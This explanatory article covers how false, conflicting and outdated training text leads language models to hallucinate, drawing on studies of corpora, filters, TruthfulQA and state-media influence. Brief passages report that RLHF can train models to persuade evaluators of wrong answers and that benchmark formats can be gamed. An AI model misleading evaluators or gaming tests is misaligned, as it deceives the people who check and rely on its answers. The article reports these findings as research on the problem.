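# Erroneous, Conflicting and Outdated Training Data as Causes of False Claims by Language Models

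## What does it mean for a false claim to come from training data?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and their answers sometimes contain false statements that are as fluent as the true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations, a term that in its broad sense covers any false or unsupported statement a model makes, whatever its cause.

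Some hallucinations occur because the model learned from text that was wrong. People publish mistakes, contradict one another, make jokes and leave outdated pages online. But a model can also produce a false statement that no document contained, and a chatbot with access to a search engine can copy one from a page it has just opened. These errors look alike to the reader, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model produces its statements.

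### From text to answers

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to give the token that does come next a slightly higher probability.

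*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity that pretraining reduces as L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], where x is a text from the training distribution, p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to that text, and E is the average over texts. The formula does not depend on whether x is true.

Suppose Ines Roth runs a company called Norvale Pumps, but of the ten sentences in the corpus that name its chief executive, seven name Mark Dunne and three name Roth. A model that gives Dunne 70% and Roth 30% has an average loss of 0.61 on those names (in natural logarithms). A model that gives Roth 99% and Dunne 1% has a loss of 3.23, so pretraining would push this more accurate model back towards Dunne. This calculation is idealised because it treats the ten sentences as interchangeable. In a real corpus the surrounding text differs, and a model may learn to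 predict Dunne in one kind of document and Roth in another.

The pretraining objective rewards a match with the text, so truth helps only as far as the text is true. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false claim that a model makes because people wrote it often, such as the claim that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis. It tests models on questions for which training to predict human text does not reward the correct answer. According to *Truthful AI* (2021), making a model larger would not by itself remove these errors, since a larger model would be better at predicting human text, the task that produces them. The paper also describes language models as "somewhat truthful by default", presumably because much of what people write in earnest is roughly right.

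Developers then turn the text predictor into an assistant through post-training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This removes some inherited falsehoods; Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But it can also reward wrong answers that people find convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared an imperfect learned reward with an "oracle" reward that tracked correctness. With the oracle reward, correctness rose while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. The model trained on the learned reward became better at persuading evaluators even when it was wrong.

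After training, a model can answer from its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights alone. It can also answer using retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the web or a database and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity use retrieval.

The answer a model gives from its training often conflicts with a document on the same question. The 2024 study *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* measured this by collecting models' answers without any document and then checking them against a real one. Answers from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, conflicted with the document on 54% of the questions in one widely used set and 82% in a set about news stories. The stronger Mixtral 8x7B had conflicts on 39% and 78%. Those models are now several generations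 old, so the percentages matter less than the fact that conflicts were common.

When a supplied document conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model may answer from either one. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaced the name in a document with a different one and found that some models still gave the answer from their weights, to a degree that depended on model size, model type and the quality of retrieval during training. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) found, by contrast, that models seldom chose the answer from their weights when the supplied text disagreed with it. A link beneath an answer therefore does not prove that the answer came from the linked page.

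The distinction affects how an error can be fixed. If a chatbot copied the error from a page, correcting the page or finding a better search result fixes the next answer. An error in the weights remains until someone changes the weights, though a good document in the input may override it.

### What goes into a corpus

Training sets typically run from 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, by the estimate in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Developers usually start from web pages and add more carefully chosen sources. The names that recur are these:

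- Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of over 300 billion web pages, without those that require a login and hence without much of social media
- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a cleaned version of Common Crawl
- Dolma, an open collection whose parts include academic papers, mathematical text and encyclopedia articles
- FineWeb, another filtered and de-duplicated selection of Common Crawl
- Wikipedia, usually as a copy from one particular date
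- books, from digitised collections and open-access publishers
- code, mostly from public repositories on sites such as GitHub

Encyclopedias can be a very small part of a language model's training data. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes both its models and their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Common Crawl supplies 76.1% of the tokens in the pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%, or about one token in 2,500.

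Ettinger and colleagues repeat the web pages that a classifier rates most highly, up to seven times, and discard pages with low ratings. A mistake on a highly rated page can therefore appear in the training data seven times. The sources also differ in age. The Wikipedia copy in Olmo 3's training data dates from March 2023, while the PDF collection runs to December 2024. Some of the text is also synthetic. In a later training stage of 100 billion tokens, 5.9% of the tokens come from generated question-and-answer "flashcards" based on Reddit, so an error in the original post could return as the answer to a question.

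Outsiders know all this about Olmo 3 because its developers published it. Many developers release a model's weights but not its training corpus. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that "open weights does not mean open data".

### Defects in the text and errors in the answer

Training data can be erroneous, conflicting or outdated. An erroneous document contains a claim that was false when it was written, such as a directory entry with the wrong opening year for a bridge. Conflicting documents give incompatible answers to the same question, as when one website gives the bridge's opening year as 1931 and another gives 1934. An outdated document was correct when it was written but no longer is, like a 2015 page that names David Cameron as the British prime minister. These defects overlap, since an old page also conflicts with its newer replacement.

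Defects are properties of the training text. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies models' false claims by what the training corpus contained.

In a Type A error, the model gets a fact wrong even though the correct fact was in its pretraining data. In one test case, a model names the wrong college for a US senator although the corpus contains the Wikipedia article with the right one.

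A Type B error occurs when the training data contains a false statement, or a fact that loses its meaning out of context. The knuckle-cracking claim is an example of the first kind. Ravichander and colleagues found examples of the second in programming advice, where models told users to load software packages that do not exist. Some of the package names were in the training data, but as private files in someone's own project.

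In a Type C error, the training data contained neither the correct fact nor an incorrect one, and the model over-generalised. For example, a model asked for a person's birthday may give a day and a month even if no document records it. Such a claim is also called a fabrication.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, where a corpus may contain both accurate news reports (Hawaii) and conspiracy websites (Kenya). Their scheme has no separate category for outdated text. An old page seems to belong under Type B, and they do count obsolete packages among their Type B sources. If the corpus also contains a newer page, the error is both Type A and Type B. The proportion of each type varies widely by subject.

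The three types don't include errors a model makes when working from retrieved text, because the relevant text is then in the input. These errors can occur even when the retrieved page is good. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the better models. In 83% of them, the model had mishandled the text it was given, and in the other 17% it had introduced outside information.

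### A worked example: the wrong head of a company

Suppose a chatbot says that Mark Dunne runs Norvale Pumps, when Ines Roth does. If we ignore the earlier count of seven sentences to three, this answer could have come about in at least six ways.

| What happened | Defect or error type | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A trade directory in the corpus lists Dunne, the finance director, as chief executive | Erroneous text; Type B | The directory turns up in a search of the corpus, and Dunne never held the post |
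| The directory names Dunne and the company's own site names Roth | Conflicting text; Types A and B | Both names turn up, and repeated questions may bring both answers |
| A 2019 news story names Dunne, who left in 2022 | Outdated text; Type B, or A and B if a newer page is there too | The claim was true on the date of the story |
| No document names any head of the company | Fabrication; Type C | A search finds neither name in that role, and answers may vary between attempts |
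| The corpus names only Roth | No defect in the text; Type A | A search finds the right name and never the wrong one |
| The chatbot fetched a page that names Dunne | Retrieval error | The log shows the page, and the answer changes when search is off |

The last test is the easiest. If the chatbot gives a different answer without search, the fetched page probably supplied the name. If it still says Dunne, the weights could produce the name without the page, which at most confirmed it. Checking the company's history then separates an outdated page from a false one, because only an outdated answer was ever correct.

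Asking the question several times is also easy, but the results are harder to interpret. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Varied answers like these suggest a guess, but consistent answers are less informative because a model can make the same guess every time. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found that models with no knowledge of a person seemed to fall back on associations, such as those between names and nationalities. If Dunne is the person documents mention most often alongside Norvale, the model might name him on every attempt even if no page in its training data calls him chief executive.

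Distinguishing the remaining histories requires searching the training corpus, which developers often keep secret. Of the models whose invented software packages Ravichander and colleagues traced, only OLMo came with its training data. For the Llama models they searched C4 as a stand-in, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they searched a public collection of web text. A page missing from a stand-in may well be in the real corpus. A search for exact wording can also miss a sentence that implies the claim in other words.

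### Why a match in the corpus does not prove a cause

Finding a document that calls Dunne the head of Norvale is not enough to show that an error in the training data caused the model's claim. The document may be about a different Norvale. Chang and colleagues met this problem when their model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and their answer key said Australia. The supporting passage described a park in London, and both parks exist. The model might also have made the claim without the document, because of everything else it had learned about the company.

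Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. They warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer.

A text can also push a model towards a falsehood that the text does not contain. In the same study by Chang and colleagues, a model completed a sentence about the language of "Présent" with "English" instead of the expected "French". Their method ranked a web page that repeats a notice that an entry is available only in English and some other languages among the most influential passages. The page contains no claim about the word "Présent". It may have made the model more likely to predict "English" after text about languages, but such rankings are estimates, and some of the passages they pick out are noise.

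Whether a document caused a false claim depends on what the model would have said if the document had not been in its training data. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) shows that answering this literally takes two training runs that are bit-for-bit identical until one receives the extra passage and follow the same procedure afterwards. Even then, the answer depends on when the two models are compared, because the measured effect of a single 194-token passage decayed as training continued.

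Most experiments therefore change many documents at once. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) retrained OLMo 2 models over short stretches of their pretraining after replacing selected documents. They first replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", just before the point where the model had originally learned it. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which made up 17.3% to 43.7% of the text. These facts were true, but the pretraining objective does not separate true sentences from false ones, so there is little reason to expect a false claim to depend only on the pages that state it.

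The comparison is more direct when researchers plant the false facts themselves. *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupted training examples, in one case changing "Italy" to "Canada", so that the model learned the false version. It then removed the ten examples per entity that a tracing method ranked as most influential and retrained the model, which gave the false answers less often. This is good evidence that the removed examples had helped to cause the errors, though a planted error has a simpler history than a rumour that has spread across thousands of websites.

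For Norvale Pumps, the test is to retrain the model without the directory page. If Dunne disappears from the answers, the page was a cause. If he remains, the page may still have contributed, because other documents could have been enough to produce the claim on their own. When the corpus is closed, nobody outside the developer can search it for the page or run this test.

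## How much false or unreliable text is in the training data?

Nobody knows what share of the claims in a large pretraining corpus is false. A corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, and checking a single claim can take a person several minutes. Auditors have therefore counted easier things, such as pages from websites with a poor reputation.

Most early audits looked for unreliable sources. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues reported a significant amount of factually unreliable text in OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web corpus used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) recounts that in 2023 analysts found pages tied to white supremacy, propaganda and conspiracy theories in another corpus, C4. Such audits show that a corpus contains bad sources, but they don't count the false claims on those pages, and they leave out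 the mistakes on good sites.

### Sites, pages and claims

A percentage of "bad data" can refer to websites, pages or individual claims, and these percentages can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical corpus has 100,000 pages from 1,000 websites, with 20 checkable claims on each page. Fifty of the sites are unreliable, and half of their pages contain four false claims each. On the other 950 sites, one page in five contains a single false claim. The total number of false claims, and of pages containing them, then depends on how many of the 100,000 pages come from the fifty unreliable sites.

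| | Unreliable sites publish little | Unreliable sites publish a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sites | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Pages from those sites | 2,000 of 100,000 (2%) | 40,000 of 100,000 (40%) |
| Pages with a false claim | 20,600 (20.6%) | 32,000 (32%) |
| False claims | 23,600 of 2 million (1.2%) | 92,000 of 2 million (4.6%) |

If the unreliable sites publish little, 83% of the false claims are on reliable sites, because reliable sites have far more pages. Deleting all fifty unreliable sites would then lower the share of claims that are false only from 1.2% to 1.0%. If the unreliable sites publish a lot, the same deletion would lower it from 4.6% to 1.0%. An audit that reported only the share of sites that are unreliable would give 5% for both corpora.

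### Counting by source

Counting unreliable sites requires a rating for each site, and few sites have one. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) mapped the links between domains (website names such as bbc.co.uk) in the December 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. After they dropped domains with few links, 45 million remained. Their credibility scores came from a dataset of about 11,500 domains scored by expert sources, including Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets. Even if all of those domains were among the 45 million, the dataset would cover only about one in 3,900.

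Kondrup and colleagues then trained models to predict the credibility scores, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. Always guessing the average score gave a mean error of 0.167. A model that used only a site's text had an error of 0.137, and the best model that used only links had an error of 0.129. Both text and links therefore carry some information about credibility, but the predictions are too inaccurate to sort 45 million domains into reliable and unreliable ones.

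Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted a narrower category, state media. They matched the outlets in State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, to 1,183 web addresses and extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb (English pages from 2013 to 2025) and its multilingual counterpart FineWeb-2 (pages up to 2024). After dropping countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing duplicates.

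In English, state media supply only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each crawl. The share is much larger in languages with little other web text, such as Uyghur (17.8%), Turkmen (8.3%) and Belarusian (7.8%). Russian and Chinese state outlets publish a great deal, but their shares are 1.0% and 0.2% because there is so much other text in those languages.

These percentages measure how much text comes from state media, not how much is false. State Media Monitor also covers public broadcasters such as the BBC, and Li and colleagues do not judge whether any outlet's reporting is true. They do separate outlets under government editorial control from independent ones. Controlled outlets account for 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages, or about 10% of all Uyghur pages. In Norwegian Nynorsk, 7.7% of pages come from state media, and none of those come from a controlled outlet. Some differences between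 outlets are also hard to classify as true or false claims. For example, a Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. (They applied the 2025 labels to all years; with the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%.) State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18% (the product of the two shares). Their share of state media rose most sharply after mid-2024, when the number of independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less. Li and colleagues think the likely reason is that publishers had opted out of web crawlers.

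The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of articles, almost certainly to influence language models, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each Common Crawl release contains about 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up one item in 50,000.

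Pages in Common Crawl also don't necessarily end up in a model's training data. DFRLab tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had trained on particular articles by giving it an article's opening sentence and checking whether it produced the rest. The model completed an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times before the model's knowledge cutoff, the stated end date of its training text. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site in Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, but a model can also train on a page without memorising it. The test is also inconclusive for Pravda, because most of its pages are newer than the model.

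Whether unreliable text gets into the training data also depends partly on chance. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, built many of its pages so that the text loads only when a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts, so the pages that DFRLab checked in the archive were empty.

### Which sites let crawlers in

Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may fetch. Crawlers can ignore the file, although earlier research suggests that the major AI crawlers that promise to respect it generally do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and co-authors looked for rules against 63 AI crawlers in the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, all rated by Media Bias/Fact Check.

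Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site. Crawlers may treat sites without the file as open. When all working sites are included, the shares are 58% and 7%, respectively.

The gap between the shares of reputable and misinformation sites that bar AI crawlers has grown quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, and by January 2024 50% did. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, matters most for pretraining because so many corpora start from Common Crawl's archive. By May 2025, about 48% of reputable sites barred it, compared with 3% of misinformation sites.

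A site can also refuse to send a page to a crawler, whatever its robots.txt file says. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting home pages under the names of two crawlers associated with Anthropic. For "ClaudeBot", 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused the request. For "Anthropic-AI", the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The difference between reputable and misinformation sites in what crawlers can fetch is therefore probably smaller than the robots.txt figures suggest, at least for these two names.

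Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data or check whether crawlers obeyed sites' rules. Old crawls can still contain pages from before a site opted out, and FineWeb uses crawls from as far back as 2013. Publishers can ask for their pages to be removed, as the New York Times did with Common Crawl, according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). Developers can also drop misinformation sites after collecting them. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism says in Fast Company Middle East's *Misinformation sites have an open-door policy for AI scrapers* that if researchers can identify untrustworthy sites from published ratings, one would hope that developers can too.

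Li and colleagues counted pages in FineWeb itself and found that the number from independent state media had fallen, which is better evidence that opt-outs change what models train on. But the decline is in pages from public broadcasters, and it does not show that misinformation sites have replaced them.

### What quality filters select

Common Crawl deliberately removes little from its archive. Baack explains that it keeps hate speech, for example, so that researchers can study it. Developers therefore train on filtered versions. When Baack reviewed the popular ones, their filters were simple and often aimed at pornography and at boilerplate such as the text of navigation menus. Newer pipelines also try to score the quality of each page. They differ in detail, but a typical one works like this:

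1. Software extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, and discards menus, error messages and very short pages.
2. It removes duplicate and near-duplicate pages.
3. A classifier gives each remaining page a quality score.
4. In some pipelines, a small language model also measures how predictable the page is.
5. Developers keep the pages that score well, sometimes with a quota for each topic so that one subject doesn't crowd out the rest.

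The scoring step matters most, and its results depend on the examples that developers choose. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier behind DCLM, a widely used open corpus. DCLM's developers trained a small text classifier to distinguish "good" examples from ordinary web text. The good examples were posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers for training chatbots, most of them generated by GPT-4. A page's score is the classifier's estimate of how likely the page is to belong with the good examples, so it measures resemblance to clear explanations and chatbot answers.

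The predictability measure is called perplexity. For a text x of n tokens, it is PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)), where p is the probability the small model assigns to each token based on the tokens before it. Garbled text has high perplexity and very repetitive text can have low perplexity, so developers may keep only pages with mid-range perplexity from a corpus that has already been partly cleaned.

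Neither score involves checking a claim. If two copies of a page about a bridge differed only in giving the opening year as 1931 or 1934, the classifier would give them almost the same score. Perplexity could even favour the wrong year if web pages repeat it more often. Both methods can also keep a fluent essay full of false claims and reject an accurate table because it is badly formatted.

Filters may still improve accuracy indirectly. Spam and advertising copy are probably less accurate than careful explanations, so removing them could lower the share of false claims. But the filters would not catch well-written mistakes.

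The way developers choose between filters does little to correct this. Meng and colleagues tested their filters by training small models on the selected pages, then measuring how well those models predicted unseen text from the same corpus and how they scored on 22 standard tests of reading, common sense and world knowledge. Predicting unseen web text doesn't reward truth, for the same reason that pretraining doesn't. The knowledge tests do, but only for the facts they cover.

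### Counting errors inside documents

Meng and colleagues also made a rare attempt to count false claims directly. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label 4.48 million documents from ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token English corpus that Nvidia selected from Common Crawl. They instructed the model to quote every verifiable statement in each document that was clearly wrong, such as a false date, number, name or attribution, and to explain the mistake.

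Gemini flagged at least one error in about 28% of the documents. Those documents had 1.25 flagged errors on average, and the average across all documents was 0.35. ClimbMix documents average about 636 tokens, so this is roughly one flagged error for every 1,800 tokens. Nvidia had already selected these documents, so the errors remained after a modern data pipeline.

The 28% is a share of documents. Meng and colleagues did not count the claims in each document, so their data do not show what share of claims are false. An average of 0.35 errors per document would mean that 1.75% of claims were false if the average document made 20 checkable claims, or 3.5% if it made 10.

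The count is probably too low. The instructions told Gemini to list only errors it was confident about. They also excluded most statements that had once been true, so the count misses much of the outdated text in the corpus. And because Gemini learned from web text, it may accept common misconceptions that it picked up in training.

The count could also be too high for other reasons. The instructions did not exclude fiction or satire, so Gemini may have flagged statements that no reader would take as fact. It may also have flagged correct statements about obscure subjects or recent events. Meng and colleagues report no comparison with human fact-checkers, which would have shown how large these problems are. The figures suggest that many documents contain an error while only a small percentage of claims are wrong, but the exact 28% is not reliable.

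### Pages written with AI

Since late 2022, a growing part of the web has come from language models, which make false claims of their own. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran them through a detector called Open Pangram. In the July 2026 snapshot, the detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of the pages.

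Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT, the share was 35%. That figure may not represent the web as a whole, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and these are not a random sample, according to Pew Research Center's methodology notes. The detector also flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, most of which must be false alarms.

In a larger study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, dating from 2019 to August 2026. After correcting for their estimates of how often detectors wrongly flag human writing and miss AI writing, they estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English pages alone, the estimate was 32.8%, about three times Pew's figure for the month before.

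Both teams used Common Crawl data and Open Pangram, so the gap must come largely from how they handled the results. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages, left out pages with fewer than 500 characters, and adjusted for AI writing that the detectors miss. Pew reported the share of pages scoring above a threshold, without that adjustment. The estimate evidently depends heavily on how researchers treat detector errors, so either number should be reported with its method.

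Both studies found that AI text is unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it makes up 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It is also more common on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Its share is 27.5% in the least-linked group and 11.6% in the most-linked group.

The share of chatbot-written text in a training corpus could be higher or lower than in the latest crawl. Pooling many years of crawls lowers it, because a lot of the pooled text predates ChatGPT. Quality filters might raise it, because a classifier trained to select text like OpenHermes 2.5 may well select other chatbot-written text too.

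Neither study measured accuracy. Both counts include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot only polished, and pages written without AI can also be false. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) did test whether factual accuracy falls as AI-written text increases, and found no statistically significant evidence that it does. But the human fact-checking covered only about 250 websites, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, and a test of that size could easily miss a moderate increase in false claims. It also covered only claims that an AI model had picked out as verifiable, so vague or misleading statements would not have counted.

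## Does misinformation in the training data change what models say?

A false claim in a corpus does not always turn up in a model's answers. The corpus may also contain pages that debunk the claim, and post-training can steer the model towards those corrections. To measure the effect of false claims, researchers have asked models about subjects that many people are wrong about. They have also added or replaced text in a model's training data and compared the answers before and after.

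### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA*, the benchmark that introduced the term "imitative falsehoods", has 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Its makers wrote questions that some people answer wrongly, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tested their early questions on the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, and dropped those it consistently got right. That left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 without testing them first.

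TruthfulQA counted an answer as truthful if it contained no false statement, so "No comment" qualified. GPT-3's best result was 58% truthful answers, with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A person with internet access scored 94% on a sample of 250 questions. With the same prompt, only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, while 42% were informative but false, and false answers of this kind are the most likely to mislead someone.

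Larger models were less truthful. The largest model in GPT-Neo/J, an open family modelled on GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass reflecting light, while the largest repeated the superstition about seven years of bad luck. The researchers' explanation was that the larger model had learned the superstition better and was imitating it.

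Another possible explanation is that the questions exploited some quirk in how GPT-3 handled their wording, since TruthfulQA had selected questions that GPT-3 got wrong. To check this, TruthfulQA changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models then did better than smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse on the original questions, although the questions had not been selected against them. The errors therefore seem to come from the subject of the questions. But this evidence comes only from the models' answers and does not trace any false answer to particular documents.

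Large models scored badly in *TruthfulQA*'s first years, but by January 2025 the highest scores often came from the most capable models, according to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a post by the benchmark's makers. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test. They credited much of the improvement to post-training, because chat models scored well above base models (models that have only been pretrained) of similar general ability.

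Even base models now seem to improve with size. The makers did not explain the change and were unsure whether it holds when a model has to write its own answer. Larger models may have become better at recognising whether a question calls for fact or folklore. Another possibility is that newer models trained on the questions and answers, which have been online since 2021.

Models can also score well on TruthfulQA by exploiting its format. Many people use a multiple-choice version in which several of the wrong options can be paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker can do well by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The test's makers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which suggests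 that they had not been relying on the trick. But *Judging by the cover* describes a simple statistical classifier that separates the new version's true answers from its false ones without the question, using six features such as the number of negations and the length of the answer.

A high score on *TruthfulQA* is weak evidence that a current model has stopped repeating popular falsehoods, because the score may reflect post-training on similar questions, familiarity with the test or the style of the answers. The benchmark's 2021 results are still good evidence that models can repeat such falsehoods, and that making a model larger did not help at the time.

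### Adding state media to a model's training

*TruthfulQA* compares models that differ in many ways. A more direct test is to change the training text and keep everything else the same. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State media control influences large language models*, as part of six linked studies, most of them about China. They measured how favourable an answer was to a government. A favourable answer can be true, so their results are only indirect evidence about misinformation.

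They first collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government-written scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They call these articles state-coordinated media. They then searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with those articles.

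About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the text reached the corpus through copies elsewhere. A filter that blocked official sites would have missed those copies. This may also help explain why Li and colleagues, who counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, found a much lower share for Chinese, 0.2%.

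Waight and colleagues point out that there are about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts copies of state media on any site but Wikipedia articles only on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copies of Wikipedia text, the ratio was 12 to 1.

For commercial models, whose training data is secret, Waight and colleagues instead chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media. They gave the first ten words to models from OpenAI and Anthropic and checked whether the models produced something close to the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, depending on the model, which was at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web text. The models had probably seen the phrases in training, but the test does not measure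 how much similar text they had seen or what effect it had.

To test the effect, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They used three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news articles
- other news from state-controlled outlets, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX

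Each model then went through the same English-language training in following instructions. For each of 144 prompts about China, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with that of a model that had received no extra Chinese text, and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick each model's answer about half the time. After only 6,400 scripted articles, it picked the trained model's answer nearly 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also raised the share, but by less.

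One prompt was a question in Chinese about whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the model trained on extra web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news also answered no and described China as a democracy.

The models differed only in the documents they had received, so the documents must have caused the change in their answers. The comparison with unscripted news also suggests that the scripted text had an effect beyond its subject matter. Waight and colleagues think that consistent phrasing makes a message easier for a model to pick up, and a consistent message is also harder to filter out than scattered mistakes.

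The size of the effect probably does not carry over to commercial models. The extra documents came last in training, and text seen recently tends to have more influence. Llama 2 had also seen little other Chinese text to offset them. The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but say they cannot know how closely their experiment resembles the way large companies train models.

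### The same question in two languages

The extra documents had the strongest effect on answers in Chinese. They had some effect in languages that share characters with Chinese, especially Japanese, and a smaller one in English. Waight and colleagues reasoned that if commercial models had also learned from state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

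In a test of GPT-3.5, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers to the same question, one prompted in Chinese and the other in English. The researchers had translated each pair into a single language so the assistants could not tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, about what chance would produce.

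With GPT-4o or Claude Opus as the judge, the difference was larger in bigger models. The Chinese answer won 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 but 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet but 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The researchers found the same pattern with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real users had typed into ChatGPT.

The researchers controlled the language of the prompt, so this experiment shows that the language caused the difference, but not why. Chinese text in general may be more favourable to China than English text, even where officials had no influence on it. Post-training may also work differently in the two languages. One result does fit the state-media explanation. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference in answers about Britain or the United States.

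In the last study, Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked models about each country's politics in that language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones.

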